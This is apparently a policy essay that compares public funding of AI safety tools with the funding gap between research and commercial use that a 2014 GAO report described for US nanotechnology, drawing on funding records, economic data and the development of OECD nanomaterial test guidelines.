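# Public Funding of AI Safety Tools and the Gap Between Research and Use Found in US Nanotechnology

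## What the 2014 GAO report said about nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is the control or restructuring of matter at a scale of about 1 to 100 nanometres. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a human hair is 75,000 to 100,000 nanometres wide. Chemists, physicists and engineers work at this scale to create materials and devices with new properties, which are used in computer chips, batteries, concrete and cancer drugs. The National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) has coordinated US federal research funding for the field since 2001. Twenty-seven units of various agencies and departments take part. A 2003 law gave some of the NNI's activities a statutory basis, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology* (2015).

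An AI safety tool is software or a documented method for testing, monitoring, explaining or constraining an AI system so that it does less harm. Examples include evaluation software, filters that block harmful outputs, monitors that flag problems while a system runs, and tests of how a system handles hostile or unusual input.

Public agencies fund research on AI safety tools, as they funded research on nanomaterials. A group of experts said that in nanotechnology, public money paid for early research and industry paid for the last steps before sale, but too little money reached the work in between. The question is whether public funding of AI safety tools leaves the same gap between a published result and a tool fit for routine industrial use. Answering it requires care about what the experts said and in what capacity they said it.

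### A summary of a forum

*Nanomanufacturing* (2014) is a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which scrutinises federal spending for Congress. Nanomanufacturing means making nanomaterials, and products that contain them, in quantity. Representatives Lamar Smith and Ralph Hall had asked for the work. The report summarises the discussion at a two-day forum that GAO held in July 2013 with 28 experts, 26 of them from outside the agency. The National Academies helped choose the participants, who came from universities, companies, government and nonprofit organisations.

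GAO classed the project as a non-audit engagement and made no formal recommendations. It said the report does not necessarily represent its own views or those of any one participant. Nobody polled the experts or took a vote. GAO's staff drafted a summary from the transcripts and sent it to the 26 outside participants, of whom 23 replied and 22 agreed with it overall. The staff then used set phrases to show how much support each point had. "Participants said" means an implicit consensus, "multiple participants" means two or more people making much the same point, and "varied participants" means people making related points without full agreement. GAO used "participants said" for the funding gap. Many of the figures and cases supporting it came from a single speaker.

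Many of the experts did nanotechnology research or ran nanotechnology companies, and GAO acknowledged that they might benefit from more government funding. It asked each of them to sign a form about investments, income and positions that could bear on their advice. Caprio (2014) wrote in *NanoBCA Recommends GAO Report on Nanomanufacturing* that NanoBCA, a trade association, and its members had also contributed information to the report. Much of the complaint that too little money reached the middle stages therefore came from people who stood to receive some of it, though they were also the people most likely to know where projects ran out of money.

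### What participants said about US leadership

The participants thought the United States probably led the world in nanotechnology research and development, but they worried about manufacturing. They also called it essential to keep investing heavily in fundamental research. A common paraphrase is that US leadership in nanotechnology was at risk because basic research was unprepared for commercial use, but the participants made neither claim.

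The participants had two kinds of evidence for a US lead in research: publications and spending. One participant presented a count of nanotechnology articles in *Science*, *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, in which US authors accounted for about 56 per cent of the 2012 total. Another thought this overstated US dominance, since the three journals may favour authors with prestigious affiliations. China had overtaken the United States in the total number of nanoscience articles in 2010. The United States appeared to lead in spending when participants added public and private money together. The shorter "capsule version" of GAO's *Nanomanufacturing* (2014), published that May, reports that two participants with expertise in the data said some countries probably spent more public money than the United States did.

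Participants described the funding gap as one of several threats to US manufacturing. American companies had moved much of their production abroad, and some high-tech manufacturers reported trouble finding skilled workers. The country played too small a part in setting international standards. It had no national vision for nanomanufacturing, and some of its universities were poor at transferring inventions to industry. Foreign governments were backing their own firms, buying struggling American ones and, according to some participants, targeting American intellectual property.

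GAO's own headings help explain the paraphrase. Its January summary was headed "What the Participants Said". In May its chief scientist, Timothy Persons, testified to a House subcommittee, and the summary of his testimony, *Nanomanufacturing and U.S. Competitiveness* (Persons, 2014), put much the same material under "What GAO Found". By then, Business Insider India's *A New Report Warns That America May Lose The Nanotechnology Race* (2014) had gone further, describing GAO as "fretting" over a lost race. The article also listed laboratory-scale production among the things that government, universities and start-ups already paid for, although GAO had placed that stage inside the gap.

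The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology came closer to the paraphrase in its 2014 review of the NNI. InterNano, a nanomanufacturing website, quoted the review's main conclusion that the country would benefit from its research only if federal agencies went beyond supporting basic and applied research and built programmes to turn it into commercial products. Even this is a criticism of how agencies organised their efforts, and it does not imply that the science was unready.

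### The two gaps

Engineers use two scales to describe how far an invention has come. The nine technology readiness levels (TRLs) run from a basic principle (1) to a system proven in operation (9). The ten manufacturing readiness levels (MRLs) rate how ready a process is to produce something reliably and in quantity. GAO's *Best Practices* (2010) explained that a joint defence and industry group developed the MRLs to help assess risks in weapons programmes. In the Department of Defense's *Manufacturing Readiness Level Definitions*, MRL 1 covers studies of what it would take to make a thing at all, and MRL 2 covers descriptions of new manufacturing concepts. At MRL 10, the system is already in production and the remaining work is continuous improvement.

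A nanotechnology company often has to advance on both scales at once, because it must invent both a product and a way to make it. Participants described a shortage of money in the middle of each scale.

The Valley of Death is a lack of funding for the middle stages of developing a technology or product. It begins once the inventors have validated the technology in a laboratory and lasts until they have demonstrated a prototype outside the laboratory, before any company takes it up commercially. The Missing Middle is a lack of funding for the middle stages of developing a manufacturing process, from proof of concept, through production in the laboratory, to the capacity to make a prototype in factory-like conditions.

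GAO drew a figure only for the Missing Middle, adapting it from a 2012 report by the Executive Office of the President. The figure has six stages from left to right, and Persons said in his testimony who pays at each one. The middle column below adds a plain-language explanation of each stage.

| Stage | What happens | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Basic manufacturing research | Engineers study how one might make the thing | Government and universities |
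| Proof of concept | They show that the method can work | Government and universities |
| Production in laboratory | They make it in small amounts under controlled conditions | Gap |
| Capacity to produce prototype | They make a working version in factory-like conditions | Gap |
| Capability in production environment | A company makes it on a real production line | Private sector |
| Demonstration of production rates | The line reaches the speed and volume that the market needs | Private sector |

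The figure's vertical axis runs from low to high investment and has no units. The dip in the middle illustrates what people in the field believed, and GAO did not provide measurements of spending by stage. After the forum, one participant wrote to GAO that there was no adequate information on who invests how much in nanotechnology, and that somebody should look into it.

Participants traced the gap partly to policy. US governments have generally preferred to let private markets find and finance the winning innovations, so federal support declines as an invention nears the market. Private investors tend to avoid projects that are expensive, take years to earn anything and may fail. An outside expert who reviewed the draft called the gap "the Badlands" and offered another explanation, that scientists know how to do research and venture capitalists know how to manage risk, but neither group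 has much of the other's skill. On that view, people who can work on both sides would help more than a fund for prototypes.

### The evidence

GAO reported that the NNI's budget came to about $18 billion for fiscal years 2001 to 2013. The request for 2014 brought the total to almost $20 billion, although annual budgets had stopped growing. The money went mainly to research and development, which under the federal definition includes basic research and laboratory-scale development but not commercialisation. The total therefore measures funding for the stages before the gap rather than the size of the gap, and GAO did not estimate how much filling it would have cost.

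The clearest cost figures came from medicine. One forum participant said that a new treatment needs $10 million to $20 million to get into clinical trials, and that a large pharmaceutical company typically offers no support until Phase II, the round of trials that looks for early signs that a treatment works. A small firm has to find the money for everything before that. Another example at the forum was a company that had used nanotechnology to design an easier-to-clean scope for colonoscopies. The company expected quick approval, but the regulator asked for a clinical trial, and trials of similar devices cost an estimated $30 million. These barriers come from the duty to prove that a medical product is safe and effective. Experts whom GAO interviewed pointed out that investors hesitate over new drugs in general, whether or not they involve nanotechnology.

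The PRINT process shows how much work can follow a first result. Researchers at the University of North Carolina wanted drug-carrying particles of exact size and shape that target cells would take up and other cells mostly would not. No suitable way to make them existed, so the researchers devised one, based partly on chip-making. They spread a liquid polymer over a template patterned with nanoscale features, and the polymer hardens into a mould. They then fill the mould with the particle material and use a film to lift out the finished particles. The process started in 2004 with three patents, and about 80 were pending by the time of the forum.

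That is good evidence that the middle stages are long, but weaker evidence that money for them was missing, since the work went ahead. Another passage in the report supports the same reading. The founder of one start-up told GAO that his company had raised tens of millions of dollars over nine years from foundations, venture capital and two federal grant programmes, which suggests that some firms do get through the middle stages with patience and several funders.

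Lithium-ion batteries were the participants' main example of an industry that grew from American research and ended up abroad. Asian factories make most of these batteries, including the nano-enhanced ones for hybrid and electric cars. One participant said that the United States "gave up on" small batteries for consumer electronics some time ago. Large vehicle batteries are made by a similar process, so Asian firms already had years of relevant experience. Cheap labour explains little of their advantage, because about 70 per cent of the cost of a car battery, which sold for $8,000 to $18,000, came from high-tech production of the cells. A123, a battery company founded by a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, went bankrupt, and a Chinese buyer acquired it in early 2013.

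This case only partly fits the funding-gap story. Congress put major funding into a domestic supply chain for vehicle batteries through the Recovery Act of 2009, and one participant credited that money with giving the country "a toehold". So public money did reach the manufacturing stages, at least for a while. GAO's own explanation was that companies such as A123 could not compete with more experienced Asian firms. The report's bibliography also lists a 2012 *MIT Technology Review* article by Kevin Bullis titled "A123's Technology Just Wasn't Good Enough". If either account is right, more money in the middle stages might have postponed the failure without preventing it.

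Multiple participants said that venture funding had "drained away" from physical sciences such as nanotechnology towards internet services, which return more money sooner. A survey of 270 American nanomanufacturers had identified limited capital as a top barrier. But one presentation put US venture investment in nanotechnology at $1 billion in 2010, and some large companies, including General Motors, financed inventions that they expected to use. GAO judged that such sums "may be far from sufficient", which is hard to check without an estimate of the need. A semiconductor expert told GAO that even very large companies may refuse to risk the money needed to bring a new technology to market.

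The sharpest complaint was about the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR), through which federal agencies give research grants to small companies. One participant said that SBIR leads a small business onto a bridge over the Valley of Death and may then "push it off the bridge". Phase I of the programme pays for early experiments or theory, and Phase II pays for further development and requires a commercialisation plan. Phase III is the commercialisation itself, which SBIR's rules bar it from funding directly.

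However, multiple participants spoke well of the programme, and some agencies had found ways around the rule. The Navy used programme money to develop some projects further. The National Institutes of Health offered award winners nine months with a business adviser, and almost 700 had accepted since 2004. GAO did not report how many of those companies sold a product.

Federal support for manufacturing research was limited and about to shrink. The National Science Foundation funded four centres that worked on new nanomanufacturing methods, mostly at early manufacturing readiness levels. An official at the foundation told GAO that funding for three of them would end in 2014 and for the fourth in 2015, and that no programme existed to support centres of this kind.

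Participants believed that other countries handled the middle stages better. They said the gaps mattered less in China and Russia, and that the European Union had set aside €2.7 billion over seven years for an institute linking business, research and higher education. These statements described budgets and intentions. Later evidence is needed to judge how well such spending worked and how US policy fared afterwards.

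### Disagreement at the forum

Participants agreed that the government should act but disagreed about how. GAO sorted their proposals into three approaches: strengthen innovation across the whole economy, support manufacturing through public-private partnerships, or design a grand strategy for nanomanufacturing. Only the partnerships were aimed mainly at the two gaps, though a grand strategy might also cover them.

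Defenders of the economy-wide approach argued that government should not pick winners. They said that officials rarely know enough about a firm's or a technology's prospects to choose well, and that early public money can give one technology an unfair advantage over a rival that would have proved better and cheaper to make. They accepted a public role in activities with spillovers, which private firms supply too little of because the benefits reach people other than the one who pays. These include education, infrastructure and basic research, but usually not building a prototype for a particular company. Some participants also expected the market to correct itself, either because the internet services boom would end or because large manufacturers would realise that nanotechnology threatened their existing products.

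One participant objected that the United States had backed particular industries, including radio, aircraft, semiconductors and computers, and that the whole economy had gained. The objection has some force, but much of that support served defence needs, where the government was itself a customer. It shows that targeted support can work when there is a buyer for the results. Others tried to fit nanomanufacturing into the spillover argument by predicting that it would be a general purpose technology, like electricity, with benefits spread so widely that no single firm could capture them.

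One participant said that nobody had firmly established that the partnerships work. In this participant's view, the mechanisms that produce successful industrial clusters are poorly understood, and building on existing clusters might be safer than founding new ones. The best example in favour of partnerships was the College of Nanoscale Science and Engineering in Albany, New York. Companies there share equipment that few could afford alone (one machine can cost over $100 million) and develop chips to a point just short of mass production. New York State at first put in much more money than its private partners, but private money later exceeded the state's share by 16 to 1, according to one participant. The college was itself built on an existing cluster, since Albany already had a semiconductor industry.

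Participants also disagreed on smaller points. Some wanted universities to invest more in technology transfer, which moves inventions from laboratories to companies, but one replied that the existing incentives for universities and researchers may be sufficient. Another doubted the shortage of skilled workers, citing a survey in which about three quarters of manufacturers had filled all their core production openings within three months, although the survey did not separate high-tech firms from others. A third warned that advanced manufacturing employs few people, so subsidies might not create many well-paid jobs.

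Outside the forum, IEEE Spectrum's *What Is the Status of U.S. Nanomanufacturing?* agreed that there was a funding gap but rejected the idea that nations were in a race. Its writer also complained that the report offered little guidance on what to fund. GAO's economists had interviewed him at length for the report, so his agreement does not independently confirm the gap.

### What the comparison requires

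AI safety tools could repeat this pattern only if public money paid for a large part of the early research. In GAO's figure, government and universities are on the left and companies are on the right, and the problem arises because the two sides do not meet. An AI company that pays for the early research itself is already on both sides and can put a tool into its own products without outside help.

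The comparison also requires middle stages that cost much more than the inventors can pay. In nanotechnology, these involve clean rooms, moulds and clinical trials. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so it has no exact counterpart to the Missing Middle. The closest equivalent is making a tool fast, cheap and accurate enough to run inside a real product, then keeping it working as the AI systems around it change. That work would have to be expensive, and the usual research grants would have to exclude it.

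Tools would then have to stall because they lacked that money. A123 shows that a company can fail in the middle stages because competitors make a better product. A safety method that works in a published experiment but misses too much in practice has a research problem, so an engineering grant would be the wrong remedy.

Finally, somebody would have to want the finished tool. In GAO's figure, the private sector is ready to invest heavily once a technology is past the gap. Companies have reason to do so for a better battery or drug, which earns money for whoever sells it, but much of the benefit of an AI safety tool may go to people who never bought it. That strengthens the case for public funding, since even opponents of picking winners accepted this kind of spillover as a reason for it. It also means that even if a programme paid for every stage up to a working prototype, there might be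 no company willing to develop it further.

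## Whether the nanotechnology diagnosis held up

The experts at GAO's forum claimed that too little money reached the middle stages of nanotechnology and that the United States would lose production as a result. Records since 2014 give some support to the first claim, but nobody has demonstrated the second. Anyone who cites nanotechnology as a warning for AI safety tools can therefore point to a probable shortage of funds but not to a measured loss of production.

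### What the government did

The forum's three approaches were general innovation policy, public-private manufacturing centres and a national strategy. No participant objected to the general policy, which includes skilled immigration, patent protection and open trade, but some thought it was not enough. One of GAO's examples of a centre was NASCENT, at the University of Texas at Austin. It began in 2012 with money from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and develops ways to manufacture nanoscale components. Under a national strategy, government, industry and universities would agree on a vision for nanomanufacturing and plan how to achieve it.

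The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists and executives, reviewed the NNI later in 2014. Its advice in *Report to the President and Congress on the Fifth Assessment* (2014) drew on all three approaches. It recommended business training for scientists who start nanotechnology companies, manufacturing institutes dedicated to the field, and "Grand Challenges" (ambitious technical goals for public and private partners to pursue together).

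PCAST also described the shortage more precisely than the forum had. To test a nanomaterial, a start-up needed a large, consistent supply of it, but there were few shared facilities where it could develop a production method, so it had to build its own plant at its own risk. A company with a new nanomedicine had to invest in a plant that met the drug regulator's manufacturing rules before it knew whether the medicine worked in people.

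PCAST's review was only partly independent of the GAO forum. It cited GAO's report and adapted its figure. The working group that drafted the review included Joseph DeSimone, whose laboratory developed the PRINT process, and Yet-Ming Chiang, a co-founder of A123. PRINT and A123 were two of GAO's main cases.

General innovation policy changed little. Small companies won $110 million in nanotechnology awards from the SBIR grant programme and a sister programme in fiscal 2012, and about $230 million in 2023. These awards still do not cover commercialisation.

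The public-private centres became Manufacturing USA, a network of institutes in which companies, universities and federal agencies share the cost of developing manufacturing technology. The government modelled it on Germany's Fraunhofer Institutes. The institutes' work runs from applied research to demonstration projects that make a new process cheaper and less risky for companies to adopt, so it covers the stages that GAO's figure marks as a gap. The first institute, America Makes, opened in Ohio in 2012 to work on 3D printing. The federal government initially put in $30 million and its partners almost $40 million. The network received $416 million in fiscal 2022 and had seventeen institutes by 2023.

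None of the first sixteen institutes was dedicated to nanotechnology. The ones for photonic chips, flexible electronics and power semiconductors came closest. PCAST (2017) repeated its call for dedicated nanotechnology institutes in its last letter to President Obama.

Manufacturing USA is therefore a poor test of the forum's diagnosis. It began before GAO published its report and was never aimed specifically at nanotechnology. The usual figures for the network also measure participation. Its membership of more than 2,900 organisations, about 63 per cent of them manufacturers, shows that companies find it worth joining, but not how many products reached a factory because of it. The consultancy Deloitte assessed the programme's design and impact in January 2017, when most of the institutes were less than three years old. That was too early to judge a programme meant to carry inventions through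 the middle stages.

Meanwhile NSF's four nanomanufacturing centres were closing, the last in 2016 according to PCAST, a year later than GAO had reported. NSF has kept paying for shared research facilities. In February 2026 it announced up to $100 million over five years for up to 16 open-access sites for quantum and nanoscale technology, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell's *NSF Will Establish National Quantum and Nanotechnology Research Infrastructure* (2026). If NSF spends the full sum on 16 sites, each will get an average of $1.25 million a year. That can help a small company make a prototype, but it is far less than production equipment costs.

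The national strategy made the least progress. PCAST suggested Grand Challenges such as cheap desalination of seawater and a nanoscale treatment for at least one major cancer, and wanted at least one challenge to deal with manufacturing. In 2015 the government announced one challenge, to build a computer that learns from data and uses as little energy as the human brain. PCAST called this a commendable start and asked for at least two more before its next review, which it wanted in 2018. That review came out in 2023, by which time the White House had announced one more challenge, Nano4EARTH, on climate and the environment.

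The forum's diagnosis called for sustained public funding for the middle stages of nanomanufacturing, but this was never tried on a large scale. The diagnosis is therefore harder to test, because there are no results from such funding to examine.

### Where the money went

The National Science and Technology Council's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President’s 2025 Budget* (2024) puts NNI funding since 2001 at over $45 billion, including the 2025 request. The following year's edition, the *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President’s 2026 Budget* (2026), puts it at nearly $47 billion, including the 2026 request. In both totals, the final year's figure is the president's request, which may differ from what Congress approved.

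The supplement also breaks the budget down by purpose, in millions of dollars:

| Purpose | 2024 actual | 2025 estimated | 2026 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational research | 1,060 | 985 | 717 |
| Applications, devices and systems | 857 | 814 | 496 |
| Research infrastructure | 251 | 250 | 212 |
| Education and workforce | 27 | 25 | 9 |
| Responsible development | 54 | 49 | 16 |
| Total | 2,248 | 2,122 | 1,449 |

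The share of NNI money for applications, devices and systems rose from under 24 per cent in 2016 to over 38 per cent in 2024. Some public money was probably moving towards the gap between research and use, but the National Institutes of Health accounted for about two thirds of the applications money in 2024. In the rest of the NNI, the share was under 19 per cent. The National Science and Technology Council cites growing defence spending as a sign that applications are maturing, yet the defence department classed about 80 per cent of its 2024 nanotechnology money as foundational research. The categories also group work by purpose rather than distance from production, so a laboratory study of a possible cancer drug can count as an application.

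A 2014 figure from PCAST comes closer to measuring the gap. Agencies requested $36.2 million for nanomanufacturing in fiscal 2015, about 2.4 per cent of the total nanotechnology request of $1.54 billion. The measure is rough, since some of this money paid for early research and other budget lines may have paid for prototypes. Still, it suggests that the middle stages were not a federal priority.

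There was more private money than the forum's discussion might suggest. According to Lux Research, a market research company, US companies spent $4.1 billion on nanotechnology in 2012, about twice what federal and state governments spent. Nobody knows how much of that went to the middle stages. Venture capital funds made very few first-round investments in nanotechnology that year, which fits the forum's account, but PCAST also offered the explanation that investors had begun to classify such start-ups under other categories.

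Public money did reach late development in at least one case. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which pays for medical defences against emergencies, invested $4.95 billion in nanotechnology from 2020 to 2022, an amount not included in the NNI's funding chart. Much of this probably went to COVID-19 vaccines, some of which use lipid nanoparticles to carry their active ingredient into cells. The government urgently needed the vaccines and was their main customer, and neither is true of most nanotechnology.

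The 2026 request would have cut NNI funding by about a third from its 2025 level, and NSF's part of it by about two thirds. It would also have reduced the share for applications to 34 per cent.

### The economic record

The most quoted economic figures come from the US Economic Census. PCAST's *The Seventh Assessment of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2023) reports that in 2017 more than 3,700 companies identified themselves as nanotechnology enterprises, with over 171,000 workers and $42 billion in revenue. The 2022 census found just over 1,600 companies, with over 207,000 workers and $44.5 billion in revenue.

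The number of companies fell by more than half, while employment rose by about a fifth. Revenue rose by 6 per cent, but consumer prices rose by about 19 per cent over the same period, so real revenue fell. Mergers and changes in how companies described themselves could explain part of this.

Neither count is good evidence about manufacturing. The census code covers companies whose main business is nanotechnology research and development, so a factory that makes nano-enhanced batteries falls under a different code. Salaries took up $20 billion of the $42 billion in 2017 revenue, as one would expect of research firms. The code was also new in 2017, so there is no earlier count to compare with.

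Patents offer another indication. The owner of a US patent must pay fees at intervals to keep it in force, and owners tend to stop paying for inventions that earn nothing. A study published in 2023 looked at nanotechnology patents granted between 2000 and 2009 and followed them to 2021. American owners kept 40.5 per cent of their American-invented nanotechnology patents for the full term, against 52.5 per cent for American-owned patents in general. (A common summary adds that 14.5 per cent were renewed "at least once", which cannot be right, since every patent kept for the full term has been renewed. The figure may refer to patents renewed exactly once.)

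The lower rate could be due to many inventions getting stuck between laboratory and market, or to the field moving so quickly that better methods soon make older patents worthless. The study's comparison of nanotechnology with other American patents cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Some inventions do spend decades in the middle stages. Metal-organic frameworks are porous crystals that can capture carbon dioxide, draw water from air or store gas. Chemists discovered them in the late 1980s and have since made more than 100,000 kinds, and their developers won the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Only some are on sale, and American companies are still working out how to make them in bulk, according to the National Science and Technology Council. Part of the delay comes from difficult chemistry, so more funding might shorten the delay but would not eliminate it.

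### Two official verdicts

PCAST and the National Academies, the two bodies that regularly review the NNI, have drawn different conclusions from this record. In 2023, PCAST treated the initiative as a success that had outgrown its original form. It credited nanotechnology with advances in microelectronics, vaccines and energy. It recommended that Congress end or substantially revise the 2003 law behind the NNI, but wanted the agencies to keep coordinating their work.

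The National Academies' 2020 review compared the United States with other countries, described a race among nations for leadership, and supported keeping the NNI. Their next review, the *Quadrennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative (2025)*, gave a more worrying assessment. It found the country at risk of losing its lead and no longer ahead on key indicators such as publications and patents in the relevant sciences. The committee opposed ending the law and recommended that Congress reauthorise the NNI within two years as a "National Nanotechnology Infrastructure", with money to renew ageing laboratories and keep the skilled staff who run them. In April 2026 the agencies were still considering these recommendations.

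The two reviews looked at different things and could both be right, since nanotechnology can be commercially useful while the laboratories that support it wear out. But the 2025 finding fits poorly with the forum's diagnosis. In 2013 the forum worried that strong American research would not turn into American products, and it blamed a shortage of money in the middle stages. If the research lead has now gone as well, that shortage cannot be the main explanation, because the decline shows up in the early stages that the government did fund.

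Some of the advice on commercialisation concerned early research rather than the middle stages. The National Academies' *Triennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2016) had a chapter on the path from research to market, and its committee recommended more investment in early-stage nanomanufacturing research to feed the existing manufacturing programmes. PCAST endorsed this recommendation. On that view, there was also too little manufacturing science to scale up.

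### Why the loss remains unproven

There is no good comparison to show whether the United States would have produced more if more money had gone into the gap. The government did not fund the middle stages of one group of nanotechnologies while leaving out a similar group. Asian battery makers had more support than A123, but they also had more experience, so their success does not show how much the funding mattered.

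A harmful shortage of money also looks much like a harmless one, because investors turn down most early projects, often for good reasons. When a project runs out of cash, its founder will tend to blame the lack of funding, while an investor will tend to blame the technology. The forum heard more from people in the founder's position.

Differing definitions make the problem worse, because an analyst can find rapid growth or a modest niche depending on what they count. Some estimates include computer chips with nanoscale features, and others leave them out. One set of estimates that GAO cited put the world market in 2010 at about $1.3 billion for nanomaterials and over $300 billion for products containing them. Lux Research estimated that worldwide revenue from nano-enabled products passed $1 trillion in 2013, while a later study by the Parnin Group put the impact of a selected list of nanotechnology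 companies on the US economy at $67 billion to $83 billion in 2022.

The statistics also undercount successful nanotechnology. PCAST noted that the Census figures omit the many companies that use nanotechnology within a broader business. Agencies increasingly ask researchers to solve a problem, such as building a quantum computer or a lighter heat shield, and let them decide whether to use nanotechnology. Once an invention is part of a chip, a drug or a battery, the statistics record it as one of those. A low count of nanotechnology firms could therefore mean that inventions failed in the middle stages, or that they got through those stages and were counted as something else.

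### Whether competition was the right test

IEEE Spectrum's writer rejected the idea of a race between nations but conceded that the framing was hard to avoid because Congress had asked GAO about competitiveness. He found it ironic that GAO's report called for more international cooperation on standards, and noted that Mihail Roco, one of the report's main sources, favoured cooperation in research.

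The objection changes what counts as a loss. An American driver benefits from a good battery wherever it is made. If the aim is for useful inventions to reach people, lithium-ion batteries are a success, and GAO's best-known example of the problem is no longer evidence of it. The relevant failures would be inventions that nobody developed anywhere, which are much harder to find.

Supporters of the competitive view reply that the location of production matters in itself. GAO describes the case for manufacturing support as resting on two claims, that a country needs a strong manufacturing base to keep innovating and that separating manufacturing from design can do significant harm. The Asian firms' head start in batteries is a fairly good example. The National Academies add that countries compete as fiercely to profit from nanotechnology as to lead its research.

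This is a reasonable argument for caring where factories are. It does not show that a funding gap moved them abroad, since labour, suppliers, trade policy and management also affect where companies build them. The gap and the race are separate issues, because a country could fund every stage and still lose factories, or leave the gap open and benefit from products that others finish.

### Evidence that would have settled it

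The simplest missing evidence is a record of spending by stage. Agencies could have recorded each project's readiness level at the start and end of a grant and tracked what private investors added. PCAST asked for better measurement in 2012 and saw little response. In 2014 it asked for common metrics in all new research and commercialisation programmes from fiscal 2016, and admitted that without them it could not say how efficiently inventions reached the market or whether current funding was enough.

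Spending records would show the size of the gap but not its effects. To measure those effects, researchers would have to take every nanotechnology project that passed laboratory validation in a given year, including the forgotten ones, and follow it for about a decade. They would record why each project stopped, using test results and rival bids as well as the founders' accounts. If most projects stopped because the material failed or cost too much to make, the forum's diagnosis would be wrong, or at least incomplete.

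Grant competitions offer a stronger test because companies that narrowly win an award are usually much like those that narrowly miss one, so a later difference between them is probably due to the money. A large difference in products sold would suggest that a lack of funding was the obstacle, while little or no difference would point to some other cause. The closure of NSF's four centres could have provided a similar test if anyone had tracked whether their unfinished projects found other backers, moved abroad or ended.

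Even a clear result from such studies would be about individual companies, but the forum's larger claim was about the country. When one firm fails for lack of money, a domestic rival may make the same product a year later. To test the larger claim, researchers would also have to trace each abandoned invention and count as lost production only those that nobody else in the United States took up.

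## The same gap in nanotechnology's own safety testing

The methods that scientists use to test whether nanomaterials are harmful are a closer precedent for AI safety tools than batteries and drug particles, which are sold as products. A test method is knowledge that others can easily copy once it is published, and most of its benefit spills over to workers, consumers, regulators and rival companies. The progress of a test is also easier to follow than that of a product, because a public list shows which tests governments have agreed to accept and which are still in preparation.

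### Early research on the risks

In 2014 GAO repeated its earlier finding that there were few tools and methods for studying the environmental, health and safety risks of nanomaterials. Models to predict how the materials behave in the environment were among the tools in short supply. Participants at GAO's forum were frustrated that after about ten years of discussion, people still knew little about these risks. A few pointed out that a company in a hurry to sell a product may not make research on worker safety a priority.

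Public money for this research was growing from a low base. An earlier GAO review found that federal agencies reported about $38 million for it in 2006 and $90 million in 2010, or about 5 per cent of all federal nanotechnology funding. For 18 per cent of the 2010 projects GAO reviewed, it was not clear that the work was mainly about risk. In 2024 the nearest category in the NNI's budget, responsible development, received 2.4 per cent of the total.

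Toxicologists already had standard tests for chemicals, but many of these rely on the chemical dissolving. For instance, to predict whether a substance will build up in living things, they usually measure how it divides between water and octanol, an oily alcohol. This measure is meaningless for nanoparticles, according to *25 years of research and regulation* (2025), a review by staff of the European Commission, the OECD and a consultancy. Nanoparticles also clump and pick up a coating from the surrounding liquid, so it is hard to know what a cell or an animal in an experiment was exposed to.

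The European Union funded many research projects on these problems, but much of the resulting science was never meant for regulators. *Environmental and Health Impacts of Graphene and Other Two-Dimensional Materials*, a review of materials one or a few atoms thick, notes that most toxicity studies use non-standard protocols because the researchers want to understand how the materials cause harm.

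### From laboratory method to Test Guideline

The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), a group of mostly wealthy countries, publishes Test Guidelines for chemicals. Under its 1981 Mutual Acceptance of Data agreement, regulators in each member country must accept a company's test results from any other member country if the tests followed a Test Guideline and the OECD's quality rules for laboratories. The OECD also publishes Guidance Documents, which describe the best available procedures, but the agreement does not require regulators to accept results obtained by following them.

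*Setting off on the right path* (Pohl, Morel and colleagues, 2025) describes how a method becomes a Test Guideline. The table simplifies that account and adds who usually pays.

| Step | What happens | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Researchers develop a test and publish results | Research grants |
| Protocol | They write instructions that other laboratories can follow | Research grants |
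| Proposal | A government's National Coordinator proposes the project to the OECD | Governments |
| Validation | Independent laboratories run the test on the same materials | No regular funder |
| Drafting and comment | Experts and member countries revise the text, often several times | Some governments; rarely research grants |
| Adoption | Member countries agree on the guideline | Governments |
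| Use | Companies test their products, and regulators accept the data | Companies |

A method must be fairly mature before anyone can propose it, with a body of published work behind it and equipment that laboratories worldwide can buy, preferably from more than one supplier. Only a National Coordinator, the official who represents a member country in the programme, can propose a method.

Validation then establishes whether the test is reliable and relevant for a defined purpose. One laboratory first repeats the test on independent samples to see whether its results agree. Laboratories in several countries then try to reproduce those results. Validation often leads to further changes, although many scientists consider their method finished before this stage.

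*Pre-validation of a reporter gene assay for oxidative stress* describes a test at this stage, which uses cells with an added gene that signals oxidative stress, a form of chemical damage. Several laboratories tried the test on three nanomaterials, including silver and titanium dioxide, and adopted it without difficulty. The researchers still called the trial a starting point for a larger validation.

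The last steps are partly negotiation, since every member country has to accept the text. Pohl and colleagues advise scientists to aim for the minimum a regulator needs to make a decision, rather than the best possible method. A test that is cheap and easy to transfer has a better chance of being accepted than a more informative one that few laboratories can run.

Standardising a test method has no set duration, but the Dutch National Institute for Public Health and the Environment (RIVM, 2025) observes that it often takes longer than a research project or a doctorate. *Importance of standardisation and harmonisation of test methods*, a brief from Gov4Nano, an EU project that helped develop several guidelines, concludes that three years of funding is not enough to take a method from proof of concept to a fully standardised test. The OECD set up its working party on nanomaterials in 2006,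 and the earliest nanomaterial guideline in the 2025 review's list dates from 2017.

The benefits are better documented than the costs. Pohl and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that accepting each other's data saves governments and industry about €309 million a year. An earlier OECD estimate, based on 2006–08 data, put the savings at about €177 million a year after subtracting the cost of taking part. Both estimates cover chemicals in general. Pohl and colleagues call developing a guideline very time and labour consuming but don't estimate what one costs, so the size of any shortage is as uncertain here as in GAO's figure of the Missing Middle.

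The OECD says that developers struggle to attract enough funding for a validation study with partner laboratories. Its *Workshop report on operational and financial aspects of validation* calls for more public money for validation, including independent peer review.

### The Malta Initiative and its projects

Despite a decade of research, several OECD guidelines still did not fit nanomaterials by 2017. During Malta's presidency of the EU Council that year, Germany asked the European Commission's research department for political and financial support to amend them and write new ones. The request led to the Malta Initiative, a voluntary network with no legal status. According to the Malta Initiative (2025), its supporters now include 18 European countries, the Commission, the European Chemicals Agency and a business group that advises the OECD.

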